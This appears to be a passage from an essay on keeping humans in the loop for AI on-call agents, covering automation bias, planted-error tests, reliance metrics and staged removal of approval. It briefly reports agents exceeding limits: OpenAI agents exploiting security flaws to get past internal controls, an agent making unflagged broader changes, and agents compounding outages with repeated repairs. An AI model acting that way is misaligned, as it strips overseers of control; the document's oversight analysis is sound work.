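The comparison with compilers also fails because companies ask responders to approve an agent's proposals, while nobody asks an engineer to confirm that a compiler worked correctly. As long as companies ask for approval, responders need to know enough to refuse it.

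The agent may also be unavailable. When Claude goes down, Palcuie has to repair it without using it. Other companies face a milder version of this problem if their agent runs on the same cloud as the failing service or depends on monitoring data that the outage has cut off.

Better agents also give engineers less practice. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to intervene. If an agent resolved 99% of 54 incidents a year, the whole team would have to resolve one itself only about every two years, which is too rare to keep anyone's skills fresh.

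How much a team should spend on practice depends on what an outage would cost if the agent were unavailable. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for processes that are simple and inexpensive to shut down, instead of training people to rescue them. A team could likewise shut down an internal reporting tool until the agent is back. Engineers need to be able to run a payment service by hand, because it has to keep working in the meantime.

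## Measuring whether the human check works, and deciding when to drop it

A team can drill its engineers regularly and still not know how many wrong diagnoses they catch on call. The figures it already collects, such as approval rates and recovery times, can look good even when the engineers catch none.

### Why approval rates and recovery times mislead

Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals, 20 of them wrong, and responders reject ten. The approval log shows a rejection rate of 10% whichever ten they rejected, but the value of the check depends on which ones they were:

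| The ten rejections | Wrong proposals rejected (of 20) | Right proposals accepted (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| All were errors | 10 (50%) | 80 (100%) |
| A random selection | 2 (10%) | 72 (90%) |
| None were errors | 0 (0%) | 70 (87.5%) |

On average, a responder who rejects one proposal in ten without reading any of them ends up in the middle row. Her two percentages add up to 100, as they would at any other rate of blind rejection. Responders are telling errors apart from sound proposals only if the sum is reliably above 100.

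Average recovery time can fall even when one incident goes badly wrong. Suppose 50 incidents took 40 minutes each last year. This year 49 took 20 minutes each, but in the other one the responder accepted a wrong diagnosis and the outage lasted ten hours. The average still fell to about 32 minutes, and the median fell to 20. A team should therefore review each of its longest outages and ask what the responder believed at each stage.

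Asking engineers how much they trust the agent doesn't help much either. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of people using AI advice in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, and warn that someone may trust a system highly just because it agrees with her. Sixteen of the studies reported how often the final decision was correct, but this also reveals little about whether the check works. A responder may have restored service because she caught the agent's error, or because the agent was right and she clicked "yes".

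### Counting errors caught and good advice accepted

A team needs to report both shares in the table together, the share of wrong diagnoses that responders reject and the share of right ones they accept. An engineer who rejected every diagnosis would catch all the errors but make the agent useless.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that even these shares leave something out. When a responder accepts a right diagnosis, she may have judged it well, or she may already have had the same cause in mind. They therefore record each person's own answer before the advice appears, and count only the cases in which either the person or the AI was right, but not both. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) writes the resulting measures as fractions. Applied to incidents, they are:

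relative AI reliance = wrong first theories that the responder replaced with a right diagnosis / all wrong first theories that met a right diagnosis

relative self-reliance = right first theories that the responder kept despite a wrong diagnosis / all right first theories that met a wrong diagnosis

The data come from the one-line theory each responder types before opening the agent's report. An entry of "no idea yet" can count as a wrong first theory, because the responder had no right answer to keep.

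Suppose responders see 40 wrong diagnoses and accept 14. In 18 of the 40 cases, they had written down the right cause beforehand. They gave it up in four of those and kept it in 14, so their relative self-reliance is 14 / 18, or 78%. The other ten acceptances came from the 22 cases in which they had not written down the right cause. Because responders gave up a right answer only four times, they probably need to learn more about the service before they need more warnings about automation bias.

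Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person and the AI start with the same answer, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does the same. On call, this omits some dangerous cases, such as when an engineer and the agent both wrongly blame the database. The two fractions also ignore cases where the engineer and the agent blame different things and are both wrong. A team should keep the simple shares next to the finer measures so that these cases still count.

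*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) raises a more basic objection, that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a formal statistical basis and can lead to contradictions. It separates how often a person follows the AI from how well she distinguishes one case from another. A team that accepts too many diagnoses of every kind may only need a stricter rule, while a team that rejects the right number but picks the wrong ones needs better evidence on the screen or more knowledge of the service.

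### A test with planted errors

Live incidents supply poor data for these measures. A team learns that a diagnosis was wrong only if someone reviews it, and a wrong diagnosis can escape review because the service happened to recover. In a planted-error test the organiser knows every answer beforehand. The materials are the same as in a drill, but the aim is to count errors, so any teaching waits until the end:

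1. Collect past incidents with a well-established cause. Where possible, use wrong diagnoses that the agent really made, since invented ones may be easier to spot.
2. Tell the engineers that some diagnoses will be wrong, but not which ones or how many. Promise to report results only for the team as a whole, or people may protect themselves by rejecting everything.
3. Give each engineer incidents she did not work on, with the usual tools, replayed data and a realistic deadline.
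4. Record her first theory, her decision, the action she would take and the observation that settled it.
5. Leave out the diagnosis in some incidents, to learn how well the engineers do without it.

The surroundings can be realistic too. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put physicians in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a data chart, an AI recommender and an experimenter who played the nurse. In an on-call version, a colleague could play the incident commander and ask for an update every three minutes.

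If the engineers accept 14 of 40 planted wrong diagnoses, the team's overreliance rate is 35%, with a 95% interval of roughly 22% to 50%. That interval is valid only if the 40 decisions are independent. If ten engineers made four each, the real uncertainty is larger, because one trusting engineer can account for several of the acceptances.

A sample this small also can't confirm a modest improvement. Suppose the team redesigns the agent's report and accepts eight of 40 wrong diagnoses in the next round. Overreliance has apparently fallen from 35% to 20%, but chance could easily produce that difference. The team would need about 135 wrong diagnoses in each round to have a good chance of detecting a real drop of that size.

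Engineers who expect planted errors will probably check more carefully than they do at 3 a.m., so the test is likely to understate how much they over-rely on the machine in real incidents. Making errors as rare in the test as they are in practice would reduce this problem but take more of the engineers' time. At ten minutes a case, a test with 40 errors takes about 13 hours if half of the diagnoses are wrong (80 cases) and about 33 hours if a fifth are wrong (200 cases).

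The published experiments cannot replace such a test. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used laypeople or crowd workers, often on tasks unrelated to the participants' jobs. A team may learn more from forty cases with its own engineers than from any of these experiments.

### Errors of different sizes

The 35% also depends on which errors the organiser planted. Morey, Rayo and Woods, who ran the nursing study, vary the errors on purpose in a method called *joint activity testing*. People work with the AI on cases where its output ranges from accurate to badly misleading, and the researchers compare the results with those of people working alone. Using this method, they found that nurses did much worse with misleading predictions than with no AI, which an average over all the cases could have hidden.

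For the payment release with the growing cache, the planted errors could range from nearly right to entirely wrong. The 14 acceptances might divide as follows (the figures are invented):

| What the diagnosis blames | Accepted, of 10 |
|---|---|
| The right release, but the wrong fault in it | 4 |
| Another change from the same evening | 3 |
| The database, which only shows a symptom | 6 |
| A service that has nothing to do with payments | 1 |

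The engineers almost always notice the biggest error but miss more than half of those that mistake a symptom for the cause. If 70% of the agent's real errors were of that kind and the rest were evenly divided among the other kinds, the engineers would accept about 50% of its wrong diagnoses on call instead of 35%. These estimates are rough because each row has only ten cases, and six acceptances out of ten are compatible with a true rate between 31% and 83%.

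The organiser should also record what each acceptance would have led to. An engineer who blames the wrong fault in the right release will still roll back that release, and customers will be able to pay again. Four of the 14 acceptances would therefore have done no harm during the incident, though they would have misled whoever wrote the postmortem.

### The argument for taking people out

Some engineers think the effort is misplaced because people should no longer confirm routine work. Tane argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (August 2026) that on-call work developed around a shortage of human attention. Teams set alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers, so they miss early signs of trouble. An agent can examine far more alerts, so he would make it the first responder and let it page a person when it can't work something out. He predicts that most teams will instead add an AI summary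 to each alert and still wake an engineer.

Tane's scheme keeps more human judgement than his title suggests. The agent investigates, writes a fix and attaches its evidence, and an engineer still approves or rejects the change. His diagram also allows the agent to run an automated fix, but he doesn't say which fixes would qualify.

He invites sceptics to try the idea on their noisiest alert, the one that everyone acknowledges without reading. For two weeks the agent posts its findings before any engineer looks, and the team counts how often an engineer concludes anything that the agent didn't. This trial favours the agent because engineers who read its answer first may anchor on it. Most firings of such an alert are also probably harmless, so almost any investigator would get them right. Even if the alert fired 30 times without a disagreement, the true disagreement rate could still be about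 10%. The trial would be more informative if engineers wrote down their own conclusions before reading the agent's.

Nawaz Dhandala, who runs the monitoring company OneUptime, describes a similar arrangement in DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026). The agent investigates a failing cluster of servers while the engineer sleeps, prepares a fix and then pages her to review and merge it. Dhandala says he would hand the pager to an agent today but would not have six months earlier. He would let an agent ship fixes alone in a test environment but says production still needs a person. Co-host Darin Pope replies that many teams have no test environment, or one that takes three hours to start. Pope also worries that an agent facing a missing value will add a line of code that tolerates it without investigating why the value was missing.

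Dhandala's engineers review architecture and changes to the data model, but they do not read every line their agents write. An engineer paged to approve a fix may be seeing the surrounding code for the first time. She can still judge whether the fix is easy to reverse, but will find it harder to judge whether it is right.

Anthropic already uses an agent as first responder for failures in the systems that test and release its code. Anthropic's *Claude on call* reports that Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Most often it proposes a fix as a code change, which the on-call engineer reviews, merges and deploys. A separate agent can increase or reduce the traffic to a new feature by itself. The article says Claude is not always right the first time but gives no error rate. Failures in these internal systems mainly delay Anthropic's own engineers, so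 the company risks less than it would with a service customers depend on.

TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* proposes instead that people check whether the system achieved the right result and stayed within its limits, because approving every action turns into a ritual. In its example, an agent repairs a network at 2 a.m. within fixed limits, and a person reads the agent's account of the changes in the morning.

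In his own counterexample, a second agent also repairs a network overnight and the morning logs look fine, but it made three other changes that were broader than intended, and nothing flagged them. Outcome review therefore works only if the logs are complete and any damage can wait until morning to be fixed, so it suits a server restart much better than a deletion.

All four authors have a commercial interest in the answer. Tane is building Polylane, a product based on his argument, and Dhandala's company makes incident tools. The TechRadar article is by a chief technology officer at the network vendor Extreme Networks, and Anthropic sells the agent it describes. They know these tools well and may be right, but none of them gives a controlled comparison of outages with and without human approval.

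### Hochstein's reply

Lorin Hochstein, who writes a blog about software failures, answered Tane the following day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He expects some teams to follow Tane's advice and thinks their agents will resolve many incidents. His objection is about the incidents they can't resolve.

Hochstein regards an on-call agent as an automatic control system, like the software that helps fly an aircraft. A controller that handles more kinds of trouble must be more complex, which makes its behavior harder for people to predict. Tane assumes that an agent will call for help when it gets stuck, but Hochstein fears that it will first try several repairs and make things worse. The engineers who join then have to understand the original fault and everything the agent has changed, possibly while it is still making changes.

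Hochstein cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents used previously unknown security flaws to get past internal controls. He concludes that agents may pursue a goal in ways no colleague would, and he doubts that better models will be easier to predict. The incident did not involve on-call work, and he presents his scenario as a forecast, so neither is much evidence of how often agents will make outages worse.

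His argument supports limits on what an agent may do unaided, but does not require a person to approve every restart. The limits could include, for example, one repair attempt per incident before the agent pages someone, a list of every change it has made, and a switch outside the agent that removes its permissions at once. The engineer would then arrive after one failed repair instead of ten. InfoQ reports that the US standards institute NIST lists the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring among the unresolved problems in its 2026 research.

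### When the agent is more accurate than the responder

Tane and Hochstein both argue from experience, while the largest body of experimental evidence comes from other kinds of work. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A value of −0.5 means that one average was half a standard deviation worse than the other.

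People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95% interval, 0.07 to 0.39). The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were more accurate than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate.

In one set of experiments in the analysis, the AI was right 73% of the time both at identifying birds and at detecting fake hotel reviews. People identified 81% of the birds correctly on their own and 90% with the AI. They judged 55% of the reviews correctly on their own and 69% with the AI, which was four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the machine.

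*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), an update by the same researchers limited to generative AI, covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. It again finds that people did better with AI than without it, by 0.53. Only 171 of the results also tested the AI alone, and in those, people working with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The shortfall shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers audited small samples of that work. The experiments also varied too much for either average to predict how a particular on-call team will do.

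A team can calculate how the human check affects its accuracy. Suppose responders reject 65% of wrong diagnoses, as in the planted-error test, and accept 90% of right ones. After a rejection, they find the true cause half the time. If the agent alone is right in 80% of incidents, the agent and responders together are right in 82.5%. If the agent alone is right in 95%, together they are right in only about 92%, because responders now turn more right answers into wrong ones than wrong answers into right ones. With these figures, the check stops improving accuracy once the agent is right about 87% of the time.

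The earlier cost calculation can still favour a check that slightly lowers accuracy, if wrong actions are expensive enough. But the team has to know whether the engineers or the agent are more accurate. A record of the agent's diagnoses isn't enough to establish this, so the planted-error test includes some incidents that engineers must diagnose without the agent's help.

A responder can still be useful when the agent is more accurate. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish errors that follow a pattern from random ones. If the errors are random, nobody can tell when the agent is wrong, so engineers should follow it whenever it is right more often than they are. But if it regularly misdiagnoses a lost cache as a surge in traffic, an engineer who knows the pattern can overrule it in those incidents and accept its answer in the rest.

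Dividing the work may be better than having a person confirm all of it. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task from the start, and their average gain of 0.22 was not statistically significant. The 2026 update found better results where people and AI divided some of the work, but the comparison was exploratory and can't establish the cause. An on-call team could divide the work by action, leaving the agent to restart single servers while people decide on failovers.

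### What EU law requires

In some cases a company may not be free to remove the person. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which covers cloud services and data centres.

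Most incident agents probably fall outside this category. The Act's introductory text describes these components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure or people's health, safety and property. One of its examples is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. An agent that explains why payments are failing does not do this, but one that manages a data centre's emergency cooling might. Classification depends on the intended purpose, so a company should take legal advice before giving a general-purpose agent a protective job like this.

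The duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A company that had to show its oversight worked could use the results of a planted-error test as evidence.

### Relaxing approval for one kind of action at a time

A team need not choose between approving everything and approving nothing. It can drop approval for one narrow class of action and keep it for the rest:

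1. *Define the class.* "Restart one payment server that has run out of memory" is narrow enough, and "fix memory problems" is not. Leave out actions that are hard to reverse, and those whose mistakes take longer than a few minutes to show.
2. *Build a record while people still approve.* Review every proposal in the class, including the rejected ones. If none of the last 60 would have done harm, the true rate of harmful proposals is probably below 5%. (With no failures, dividing three by the number of cases gives a rough upper limit.)
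3. *Find out what the check contributes.* Keep it if, for this class, rejections have prevented more harm than they have caused.
4. *Set limits before letting go.* The agent may restart one server, once per incident, and must then page someone if the failures continue.
5. *Keep looking.* Review all results the next working day, and still send one proposal in ten to a person, chosen at random. Without that sample, the team would no longer know whether its engineers can spot an error in this class.

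Few actions will qualify quickly. A team with 54 incidents a year that restarts a server in a third of them needs more than three years to collect 60 restart proposals, and the model will have changed long before then. Failovers are even rarer, so approval will stay in place for them. The team can shorten the wait by replaying old incidents, but a replay can't show how the live service would have responded to the restart.

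The team should restore the approval requirement much faster than it dropped it, as in the scheme on AWS's architecture blog. One harmful action should be enough to bring it back, as should a new model or a major redesign of the service. The on-call engineer should be able to restore it with a single command during an incident and explain her reasons later. If the agent does harm in 1% of cases, a run of 50 restarts has about a 40% chance of triggering the rule, so a fairly reliable agent will sometimes need approval again. This is acceptable because approving a restart takes little time.

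The restriction should cover only the class that went wrong. The blogger tian argues that promoting agents on evidence and limiting the scope of each demotion works better than banning automation after one bad night. If the agent restarts a healthy payment server and interrupts its customers, it must then ask before every restart. It can still read logs and take failing servers out of traffic if the team had already cleared it for both. Once engineers have corrected the fault, the count towards 60 starts again from zero.
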